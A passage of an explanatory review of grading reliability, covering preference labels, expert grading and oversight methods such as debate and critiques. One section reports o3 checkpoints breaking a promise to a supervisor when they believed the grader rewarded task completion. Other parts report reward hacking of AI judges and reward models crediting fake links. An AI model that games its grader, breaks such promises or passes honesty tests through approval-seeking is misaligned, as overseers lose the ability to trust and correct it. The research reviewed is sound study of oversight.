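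When they compared replies directly, two students gave the same verdict 59 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. When Dsouza and Kovatchev worked out the preferences from the separate ratings, agreement was 54 percent and kappa was 0.38. These results give little support to the many developers who prefer comparisons because they expect them to be more reliable than ratings.

The students were not very consistent with themselves either. The same student favored the same reply in both formats 60 percent of the time, only slightly more often than two different students agreed when comparing replies directly. The difference is larger in kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0.50 for the same student, 0.40 for two different students).

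Changing the format also changed which conversations annotators disagreed about. The amount of disagreement about a conversation in one format correlated at only 0.2 with the amount in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few conversations are ambiguous in themselves, and that disagreement depends mainly on the format and the choice of annotators.

The data don't fully support this conclusion. With two graders per conversation, chance strongly affects which conversations they disagree on, as with the pairs of physicians in HealthBench, so repeating the *same* format would also have produced a partly different set of disagreements. Nobody repeated a format, so the effect of the format can't be separated from ordinary inconsistency.

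Dsouza and Kovatchev also used AI models with up to 8 billion parameters as annotators. Most pairs of models agreed with each other at a kappa above 0.8, far more than the students did, but the models agreed only moderately with people. The conversations that divided the models were almost never the ones that divided the students. A developer who replaced people with these models would get more consistent labels, but the labels would not reliably reflect human judgment.

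### When more than one answer is right

Some disagreement comes from the grading form. "Red" and "green" are equally good answers to a request for a color of the rainbow. Two graders who have to pick one will agree only half the time, even though they hold the same opinion.

Guerdan and colleagues describe this process in two steps. A rater first forms a set of ratings that seem reasonable, then picks one if the form accepts only one. AI judges differ widely in how they pick. On a task about whether summaries were fluent, the researchers estimated that a judge that answered "not fluent" would also have accepted "fluent" 10 to 53 percent of the time, depending on the model. The researchers recommend collecting the whole set of reasonable ratings where possible, so that whoever uses the ratings can decide how to handle unclear cases. A strict content filter, for example, might remove any comment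 that is toxic on at least one reasonable reading.

Results from forms that let people state no preference support this argument. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students gave different verdicts on 41 percent of the conversations, but they chose opposite replies on only 19 percent. In the other disagreements, one student had a preference and the other had none. If the form had forced a choice, some of the students with no preference would have picked the opposite reply by chance.

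Graders can use a tie option to avoid reading closely. Two graders who both overlook a wrong date will report a tie between a right answer and a wrong one.

Malik and colleagues test how reward models score answers that are equally good, such as different correct answers to a question that asks for a color. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct answers. Otherwise, training could push a model toward always saying "red" more strongly than toward answering correctly.

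### What training does with grader error

Random mistakes shrink the measured preference without reversing it. Suppose 80 percent of people would prefer A after careful reading, but every grader clicks the wrong answer 20 percent of the time. The observed share preferring A is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent, and A's lead in log-odds falls from 1.39 to 0.75. The main drawback is that detecting a slight preference takes nearly three times as many comparisons.

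A model trained on human choices learns the biases its graders share. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. A reward model trained on those choices would give points for made-up links, and training it on more choices like them wouldn't fix this.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warns against testing a model with the graders who trained it, because the model may have learned to exploit their quirks. OpenAI therefore also tested InstructGPT with separate graders, who preferred its answers about as often as the original ones did. This makes it unlikely that the model had merely learned one team's quirks. But both groups came from the same vendors, so they may share habits that this comparison would not reveal.

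Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether reward models for summaries learn best from pairs that graders agree about. They trained models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a random sample, and a mix that matched the range of agreement in the full data. The mix produced the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set produced clearly the worst.

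The models trained on these sets also had different strengths. Scores from the model trained on the mix correlated at 0.74 with expert ratings of a summary's relevance, compared with 0.51 for the model trained on the high-agreement set. For factual consistency with the original article, the high-agreement model did much better, with a correlation of 0.75 against 0.35. Graders agree most easily when one summary is obviously worse, so a set chosen for agreement contains few of the close comparisons that a reward model also has to learn.

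Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, a paper from the AAAI conference, reached a similar result with a simulated walking robot. Fifty people judged each pair of movements, and the researchers trained the robot on 100 pairs chosen in different ways. A score of 1 means that it did as well as a robot trained on the task's official reward formula:

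| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Judges agreed most | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Judges agreed least | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Low agreement was bad for training, but high agreement was no better than a random choice and sometimes worse.

Over ten rounds of feedback, agreement among the human judges (kappa) rose from about 0.1 to 0.45. Yet after the last round, robots trained on human choices fell behind those trained on choices computed from the official formula, scoring 0.61 against 0.96 on standing and 0.80 against 0.91 on walking. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to give useful guidance once the behavior is close to the target.

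Rising agreement doesn't usually suggest a harder task. People may instead have increasingly agreed on a standard that wasn't the official one. The robot they taught to "walk" was running, with both feet off the ground at times. The computed choices also had an advantage because the same formula produced them and scored the final result.

For text, there is more direct evidence that answers are harder to compare when they are similar in quality. The researchers judging summaries agreed least when one model had written both summaries, and Anthropic's reward models became less accurate when both replies had high scores. Anthropic notes that this drop in accuracy could also be because the training data contained few replies that good.

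### Models that aim at the grader

In the cases so far, the model picked up graders' mistakes without any notion of a grader, but a model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training.

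They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. How often it broke the promise depended on what it believed about the grader:

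| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, later versions were also more likely to follow the grader over users or developers on harmless matters such as quotation mark style. When the conflict in the documents was between two authorities other than the grader, the models' behavior changed much less over training, so later versions had probably not just become more responsive to any authority.

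The results come from a single training run with an automated grader and no safety training, so they don't show how often released models behave this way toward human graders. But if a model does optimize for its grader's approval, mistakes that graders share become more dangerous. A model that has learned that graders don't check links can exploit this wherever it helps, whereas a model that imitates popular answers includes a broken link only because graders happened to like some. Højmark and colleagues add that a model optimizing for approval may also score well on honesty tests, because those have graders too.

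### One score for everyone, or a model of who disagrees

A single reward score is simple, needs relatively little data and gives every user the same assistant. Combining everyone's choices is also right when graders disagree mostly because some of them made a mistake, such as missing a wrong date. And on some matters, such as whether to help with a dangerous request, a developer has to settle on one policy regardless of how graders split.

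Lambert objects that people's preferences don't meet the conditions for representing them with one number, since they change over time and with how a question is asked. Even when each person's preferences are stable, a single score for each answer may not capture the preferences of a group that disagrees. If three equal groups rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model has to give all three answers the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair. Lambert also cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting rule can combine individual rankings into a collective one and meet a few basic standards of fairness.

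The alternative is to model who disagrees. Dsouza and Kovatchev describe work by Siththaranjan and colleagues, who argue that combining preferences favors the majority and ignores minorities. They also describe work by Poddar and colleagues, whose reward models infer the type of user and outperformed existing approaches by 10 to 25 percent. Such a model could give a detailed recipe to the 40 percent who want one, and give lay readers and literary experts the prose each group likes.

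Developers need to know why people disagree, not just who disagrees. Someone who believes that people use only ten percent of their brains will reliably prefer answers that repeat the claim, and a reward model fitted to that person would learn to score those answers highly. Developers would have to separate tastes, which an assistant can reasonably follow, from mistakes, which it should correct, and they can't do that from the choices alone. Individuals are also inconsistent. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study favored the same reply only 60 percent of the time when the format changed, so a few choices are an unreliable basis for modeling any one user.

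## Professional and scientific work

AI systems also produce work that a client or employer would otherwise pay a professional for, such as a property valuation, a slide deck or a legal memo. Anyone in the occupation can check the facts in this work, but good professionals differ on what to emphasize and how to present it. Experts may therefore agree almost completely about the facts but much less about the quality of the work as a whole.

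### Three studies of professional tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For each task, experts in the occupation received the request and its reference files, then ranked at least two unlabeled pieces of finished work, such as reports or spreadsheets. The main results compare each model's work with a human professional's. A comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71 percent of the time.

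In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) describe a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 tasks that depend on visual material, such as blueprints, circuit diagrams and X-rays. The professional who wrote each task also wrote its rubric, and the rubrics average 71 pass/fail criteria. Three experts independently checked one AI deliverable for each of 50 tasks. Any two of them gave the same verdict on a criterion 99.8 percent of the time.

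Business schools teach with cases, which describe a company's problem and ask students what it should do. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) put questions from 238 such cases to AI models. To check their automated grading, they recruited three people with experience of grading cases. Each grader read the case and the instructor's solution and wrote a rubric before seeing and scoring the AI's answer. On the ten answers that all three graded, two graders' scores were within ten percentage points of each other 46.7 percent of the time.

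All three studies also compared an AI grader with the human ones:

| Study | What the graders decided | Who set the criteria | Agreement between people | AI grader's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Which deliverable is better | Each expert | 71% | 66% |
| MKA | Whether a deliverable meets a criterion | The task's author | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| Business cases | What share of the criteria an answer meets | Each grader | 46.7% within ten points | 40% within ten points |

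The AI grader's figure was slightly below the human figure every time. The last two columns rise and fall together partly because inconsistent human grades lower both.

### How the question and the rubric change the result

Suppose an AI system prepares a quarterly report with every figure right but a cluttered layout, and an accountant prepares one that looks good but has one wrong subtotal. Two experts notice both flaws. If they have to grade whether the subtotal is $4.2 million, they will agree about both reports. If they have to choose the better report, one may pick the accurate report and the other may pick the attractive one, because a client could use the attractive one once someone corrects a single number.

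The two experts can agree about every detail of the accountant's report and still score it differently if each writes their own rubric. Suppose one rubric has four criteria and the other has twelve, and both include one for correct figures. If the report fails only that criterion, it scores 75 percent on the first rubric and 92 percent on the second.

The business-case graders' rubrics had an average of 10.7 criteria, and two graders' rubrics for the same question differed by an average of 3.6 criteria. One answer got scores ranging from 0 to 100 percent. All three graders had read the same instructor's solution, so a shared reference answer wasn't enough to make them agree. Patel and colleagues attribute the wider gaps in scores to differences in how detailed the rubrics were and in what graders required for partial credit.

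When the graders later saw the benchmark's automated rubrics, they judged 96 percent to be either closely aligned with their own or different but still valid. This is weaker evidence than the independent scores, because people often accept a plausible list once they see it. Still, it suggests that a business case has many acceptable rubrics and that an answer's score depends on which one the grader writes.

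GDPval's experts had to weigh correctness, structure, style, formatting, appearance and relevance against one another without a rubric. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so an expert's priorities could decide the winner. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, including black squares in more than half of its PDFs. A prompt that told it to check its files more carefully removed the squares and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points, although the prompt also asked it to check its facts. Missing information was probably a smaller cause of disagreement, since experts rated 89 percent of the tasks as well specified.

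MKA's experts only decided whether the deliverable met each criterion. Each task's author had already given every criterion a weight from 1 to 5. Another professional might have chosen quite different weights, but the 99.8 percent figure would not reflect that disagreement. It also would not reflect errors in the rubric, although a second professional with the same job reviewed every task and should have caught some of them.

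Graders can disagree even when they use a fixed rubric. The physicians in HealthBench also used fixed criteria, but they gave the same verdict only 77.5 percent of the time, and Google's graders agreed on about 80 percent of patches. MKA's criteria are more specific because they state the expected value, the allowed tolerance or the property a file must have. The expert mostly has to find an item and compare it with the criterion, and Singh and colleagues attribute the near-unanimous verdicts to this.

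Researchers could isolate the effect of the question by having the same experts grade the same deliverables in two ways, by choosing the better one and by checking each against a rubric. GDPval's public tasks now come with expert-written rubrics, which Singh and colleagues used with their AI grader. If experts disagreed about which deliverable was better but agreed on nearly every criterion, their disagreement would have to come from how they weighed the criteria or from qualities the rubric left out.

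### Other differences between the studies

The three agreement figures measure different things. GDPval gives two experts a score of 1 if they make the same choice, 0 if they prefer opposite deliverables, and 0.5 if one has a preference and the other calls a tie. The average was 0.708. The experts could have reached that average by making the same choice 71 percent of the time and opposite choices 29 percent of the time, or by making the same choice 50 percent of the time, opposite choices 8 percent, and having just one of them call a tie 42 percent. Experts who chose among the three verdicts at random would average 0.56. Because of the half credit, the simple formula for turning agreement into an error rate doesn't strictly apply to GDPval.

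The business-case figure is much less certain than the other two. Three graders and ten answers give 30 pairs of scores, and 46.7 percent is 14 of them. Even if the pairs were independent, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way, and they are not, because one unusual rubric affects two pairs at once.

MKA's experts graded only part of each rubric. Singh and colleagues left out criteria with a weight of 1 or 2, which make up nearly half of the benchmark, and removed some redundant criteria that good deliverables had passed. Removing easy passes should have lowered agreement, if anything. The experts marked about a third of the remaining criteria as failed, so the high agreement (kappa = 0.996) did not come from passing almost everything.

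Agreement of 99.8 percent is remarkably high for people checking dozens of items in a row. If the experts' mistakes were independent, it would imply that each expert was wrong about once in a thousand items. The same calculation gives an error rate of about 5 percent for the judges in the Open Proof Corpus. Some difference is expected because looking up a number is far easier than finding a gap in a proof, but a replication by another team would still be valuable.

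Even with such reliable criteria, small grading errors add up. MKA's AI grader differed from the experts' majority verdict on 3.8 percent of criteria. If those errors were independent, it would grade a rubric of 71 criteria without a mistake only about 6 percent of the time. Singh and colleagues therefore don't report how often a model passes every criterion. The grader's weighted scores for whole deliverables still correlated at 0.966 with the experts' scores, because a few errors barely change an average.

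The business-case study does report the stricter measure, the share of questions on which a model met every criterion. The choice of measure can change the result a lot, even when the answers and the grader stay the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4 percent of the criteria on average, but it met all of them on only 49.6 percent of questions.

Unreliable grades for single answers can also produce a stable ranking of models. Patel and colleagues had three AI judges grade three models' answers to all 615 questions. The judges ranked the models identically on only 35 percent of individual questions, but their average grades over all questions produced the same ranking. This is a modest test because there were only three models to rank, and the judges could still share a bias.

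Experts also agree less when the outputs are similar in quality. In GDPval, they agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to distinguish from a professional's. The best model in that study matched or beat the human deliverable 47.6 percent of the time. Newer models come closer to professional work or surpass it, so experts might agree less than 71 percent of the time when comparing these models' work with a professional's.

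The experts in GDPval may have recognized some of the work as AI-generated. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. If the experts shared a prejudice against AI, recognizing its work would make them agree more often without making their verdicts more accurate.

### Work for a particular employer or client

Graders have a clearer standard when they will use the work themselves. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI progress, tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it expects of human work. In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

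Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports hand-graded results for six models. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached contractor level at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, though they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

The 17-point gap may reflect abilities that benchmarks miss, such as picking out the most important finding in a set of results. It may also reflect Epoch's own preferences, which are the right standard for deciding whether Epoch can hand a task to a model. But we would want graders at other organizations to reach a similar verdict before concluding that Fable 5.2 is better at research work in general.

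Whether work passes also depends on how strict the graders are. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the patches that human developers had written, and a demanding research manager might similarly reject some of a colleague's work. The finding that no model met the employee standard is therefore most informative if employees' own work would usually pass the same grading.

Epoch could not have relied on the models to grade themselves, because Hong found that they preferred their own output to better human work. GDPval's GPT-5-based grader also agreed less with experts when it judged capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models favor their own responses.

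*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies a client's standard to a wider range of work. It gave AI agents real freelance projects, and evaluators decided whether each result was at least as good as a human professional's. When the index came out, the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects.

At such a low pass rate, two evaluators would agree on at least 95 percent of the projects even if they never accepted the same one. A more useful measure would be how often a second evaluator accepts a project the first one accepted.

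Agreement between evaluators becomes more informative as the agents improve. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3 percent of the projects. If two evaluators each accepted that share of projects at random, they would agree only 52 percent of the time, so 95 percent agreement would now be good evidence of a shared standard. Both evaluators could still overlook the same fault, such as the misshapen 3D model in GPT-5.5's bathroom design.

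### Criticisms of scientific papers

In scientific peer review, experts read a paper before publication and list its faults. AI systems can now write such reviews too. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature-family journals.

The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated it significant, marginally significant or not significant. If it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the reviewer had provided enough evidence. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist rated the same criticisms independently:

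| Question | Criticisms by | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | Humans | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Is it correct? | AI | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| How significant is it? | Humans | 60.2% | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| How significant is it? | AI | 59.3% | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Is there enough evidence? | Humans | 83.9% | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| Is there enough evidence? | AI | 94.3% | 0.29 | 0.94 |

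The scientists agreed much less about significance than about correctness. They had three options for significance instead of two, which makes agreement harder, but AC1, which accounts for the number of options, also fell by about half. One scientist may think a missing control experiment undermines a paper's conclusion, while another considers it a minor omission. The scientists had no training session, so some of the disagreement may come from different ideas of what "marginally" means. Worked examples might reduce that disagreement.

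On correctness, kappa and AC1 give opposite impressions because the scientists considered most criticisms correct. The paper relies on AC1 and describes agreement on correctness as "almost perfect". The published counts allow a closer look. Two scientists' ratings of significance could be compared only if both had called the criticism correct, so the number of these comparisons shows how often they both did:

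| Verdicts of the two scientists | Human-written criticisms | AI-written criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Both: correct | 470 | 273 |
| One correct, one incorrect | 87 | 42 |
| Both: incorrect | 11 | 25 |
| Total | 568 | 340 |

At least one of the two scientists rejected 98 of the human-written criticisms, but both rejected only 11. When one called a human-written criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 20 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for AI-written criticisms. The low kappa is therefore informative, because the scientists agreed that most human criticisms were right but rarely agreed on which ones were wrong.

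Mistakes in the AI reviews may have been easier to recognize. The AI reviewers repeatedly complained that a paper lacked something it explicitly contained, which any careful reader can check. They also had to state one main point and quote evidence for it, while human reviewers wrote freely. Scientists were instructed to reject a criticism if they doubted any part of it, so they could easily disagree about a loosely worded paragraph from a human reviewer.

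These differences matter for the study's main result, that the best AI reviewer outperformed the best human one. Scientists rated 60.0 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, highly significant and well supported, compared with 48.2 percent for the human reviewer they rated best on each paper. GPT-5.2 was correct less often than that reviewer (86.2 percent against 92.3 percent), so its lead came mainly from significance, one of the questions on which scientists agreed least.

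A shared preference may have contributed to this lead, for example if the AI reviews' orderly format impressed the scientists. The rules may also have helped the AI reviewers, which could make at most five criticisms and were told to include only significant ones. Human reviews averaged about nine criticisms and could mention typing errors. The paper treats the limit of five as a stricter test for AI, but leaving out minor points also raises the share of criticisms that are significant.

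Reviewers differ in what they notice as well as in how they rate it. One study estimated that a second human reviewer raised only about 26 percent of the first one's criticisms. Two reviews of the same paper can therefore be entirely correct and still have little in common.

### Two committees for the same conference

Editors and conference committees turn such reviews into decisions. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tested how consistent these decisions are by sending about 10 percent of its submissions to two committees that worked independently. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports that, of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 49.5 percent in 2014 and 50.6 percent in 2021.

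The committees disagreed about 26 percent of all submissions in 2014 and 23 percent in 2021. Disagreement was more common among accepted papers because most submissions are rejected. In 2014, of every 100 papers, both committees rejected about 61 and accepted about 13, and they split on the other 26. A paper accepted by one committee therefore had only about a one in two chance of being accepted by the other, even though the committees agreed on 74 percent of all papers.

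The decisions were still far from random. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery, each would have rejected 75 percent of the papers the other accepted, instead of 50 percent. The published rates imply a kappa of about one third in both years, close to the 0.34 for the significance of human-written criticisms, although the two measure different things.

The committees had to decide whether a paper was good enough for a conference that accepts only about a quarter of submissions, which meant comparing its importance with that of work on quite different subjects. This is harder than deciding whether a paper is correct, and two committees could agree that a paper had no errors and still disagree about accepting it. Referees of the AI proofs in First Proof agreed more often, probably in part because they only had to judge whether an argument held up.

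An AI reviewer that predicted one committee's decisions 75 percent of the time would do about as well as the other committee. But researchers could not tell from that score whether it understood the papers, since a system that rejected everything would also be right about 75 percent of the time.

### When the expert's answer is wrong

Some scientific questions have a definite answer that leaves almost no room for opinion. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) used 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of them. Several answers had at first counted as wrong because they differed from human solutions that turned out to contain errors.

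Adding more graders would not have prevented this, because they would all have compared the model's answers with the same faulty key.

As models improve, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of their apparent failures. Suppose experts wrote the reference answers to 50 problems and got 3 wrong. A model that solves half of the problems will have about 26 answers marked wrong, only one or two of them because of errors in the key. A model that solves 49 will have about four marked wrong, and about three of those will be correct answers that the key has wrong.

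Researchers naturally recheck the answers that don't match the key. This can reveal correct answers that were marked wrong, but it misses wrong answers that were marked correct because the model repeated the human expert's mistake. To find those, someone has to solve the problem independently, even when the model and the key agree.

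## Judges helped by AI: results by type of task

An AI system that can find a mistake in an expert's physics solution could also point it out to the person grading it. If such help worked on every kind of task, people could grade work they now grade badly or can't grade at all. Researchers have tested several kinds of help, mostly on questions with an answer key, so that they can count how often the person who decides, usually called the judge, is right with and without help.

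### Asking the model

In the simplest kind of help, the judge reads a question, asks a model anything they like about it, and then chooses an answer. Bowman and colleagues tested this in their 2022 sandwiching experiment, using two sets of multiple-choice questions with answer keys, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists of exam questions up to professional level. QuALITY asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

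Five people worked on 100 questions from each set, MMLU and QuALITY. With the model's help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they had on their own. These results exclude one person in each group who did far better than the others without help (84 percent compared with the others' 57 on MMLU, and 89 compared with 49 on QuALITY), because the design requires judges who are less able than the model to answer the questions.

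People can beat a model this way without catching any of its mistakes. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 percent of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring 55 percent. The model is right 65 percent of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest, they score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.65, or 79 percent. With a model that is right 95 percent of the time, the same strategy gives 97 percent, only 2 points better than the model.

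Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed Bowman and colleagues' data in *Confirmation bias* and suspect that this strategy explains some of the gain. On MMLU, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They may have asked more about the harder questions, but the pattern doesn't support the idea that cross-examining the model produced the gain.

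Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own on subjects most people know little about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, one marked correct in an answer key. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with an OpenAI model, and answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Its initial answer was right for three of each person's four questions.

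People's accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, but copying the model's initial answers would have scored 75 percent. In the 192 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong, people got the right answer 72 times, although in 20 of those the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In the 576 cases where its initial answer was right, they ended up with the wrong answer roughly 100 times.

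Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall (73 percent against 69).

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and then decided. Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73 percent and those without it 74 percent, while GPT-4's own answers were 75 percent correct. Experts thought that only about 40 percent of the research questions were likely to help, so a better list might have helped.

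Doing research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Ten other people did the task without AI and also averaged 73 percent. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants who had seen the model's answers.

### Consultancy and debate

In consultancy, researchers assign the model one of two answers, and it argues for that answer whether or not the answer is right. The judge questions the model and then chooses. In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and try to expose the flaws in each other's case. In each round, both copies read the earlier rounds and then write at the same time. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks an answer.

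Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compared these methods on QuALITY questions with the story hidden from the judges. The models could read the story and quote from it, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Accuracy was:

| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

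People who can read the story answer at least about 89 percent of these questions correctly, so debate made judges who had never seen the story almost as accurate as readers.

The task suited debate well. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous, so judges never had to settle matters of interpretation. The debaters could also quote passages from the story, which the judges couldn't read. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the text, so some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than from better judgment.

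Consultancy is also a weak baseline. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50 percent. The assistants people use mostly try to give the right answer. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method helped human judges more than hearing a modern model argue for the answer it chose.

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by having them write several versions of each argument and keeping the one another model rated most convincing. Model judges became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were. Training on human approval can likewise raise approval without raising correctness, and debate adds an opponent in the hope of preventing this. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many judges in an earlier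 consultancy experiment went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent could have brought up again.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate with weak models as judges and reported results separately for mathematics, coding, logic, questions about images and other tasks. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that it could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

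Carro and colleagues tested debate on claims about ten scientific and technical developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. About half of the 507 human participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Each person chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

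This gain is less certain than it looks. The debate group had 92 members, judging by the percentages. It happened to start below 50 percent, so people who dropped their first answer and guessed would have improved on average, and its final score is within the margin of error of 50 percent. But two other groups also read a debate before discussing it. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48 to 59 percent among 324 people, which is clearly better than guessing. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

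Model judges did not benefit in the same way. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

Debaters' style of argument also affects human judges' verdicts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories with known culprits. Changing one side's style of argument shifted verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points. The experiment gave this advantage equally often to true and false accusations.

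### Reading a critique

A critique is a model's account of what is wrong with a piece of work. The grader reads the work and the critique, checks each alleged problem and then judges the work. This method suits work whose errors are easier to confirm than to find, such as a program that crashes when it receives an empty list. In OpenAI's studies, critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in code written by models, but the critiques sometimes described problems that did not exist. Elasky and colleagues, who review this work, add that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to critique.

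Elasky and colleagues tested models as judges on programming problems with tests and visual logic puzzles with known solutions. One model wrote a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of the five combinations of models, adding the critic raised the judge's macro F1 by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two.

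The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Five combinations are too few to establish this as a rule. If the pattern also holds for people, graders who lack the time or skill to check a critique will gain little from reading one. A full debate, in which the author and critic replied to each other, did not measurably improve on a single critique.

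An opponent may also help during training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model is trained on an AI's judgments instead of human ones. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, 2026) reports that, on mathematical tasks, a model trained this way learns to fool the AI judge into giving high rewards, and that adding a debate opponent reduces this. The study instructs the judge to reject any solution that relies on an advanced result without proving it, because that result might not exist. The referees at First Proof caught an invented citation of this kind, but they were specialists in the field.

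### Splitting a judgment among specialists

When no one person knows enough to judge an answer, several specialists may each be able to judge part of it. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose asking specialists only to rule out options. For example, a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out a heart problem.

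The method requires multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to one specialty. For each question, the researcher picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in their field. If the specialist says yes, the researcher has the correct answer. If the specialist says no, that rules out one option, and the researcher checks whether the AI system chose it. A wrong system often avoids the ruled-out option by luck, so the researcher has to correct for this. With K options:

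accuracy = (K − 1) × share of ruled-out options avoided − (K − 2)

Suppose each question has four options and the system avoids the ruled-out one on 90 percent of questions. Its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.90 − 2, or 70 percent. Ruling out one option gives less information than a full answer, so at this accuracy the researcher needs almost four times as many questions for the same precision. The formula also magnifies errors in the measured share, so with 16 options an error of one percentage point changes the estimate by 15 points.

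Yin and colleagues used existing answer keys to simulate the replies of perfect specialists, and no real specialists took part. On exam-style benchmarks, they estimated accuracy by combining a few full answers with many ruled-out options. In four of five tests, the estimate was within one point of the accuracy measured with the full key. In the fifth, on a small set of science questions, it was 5.6 points too high.

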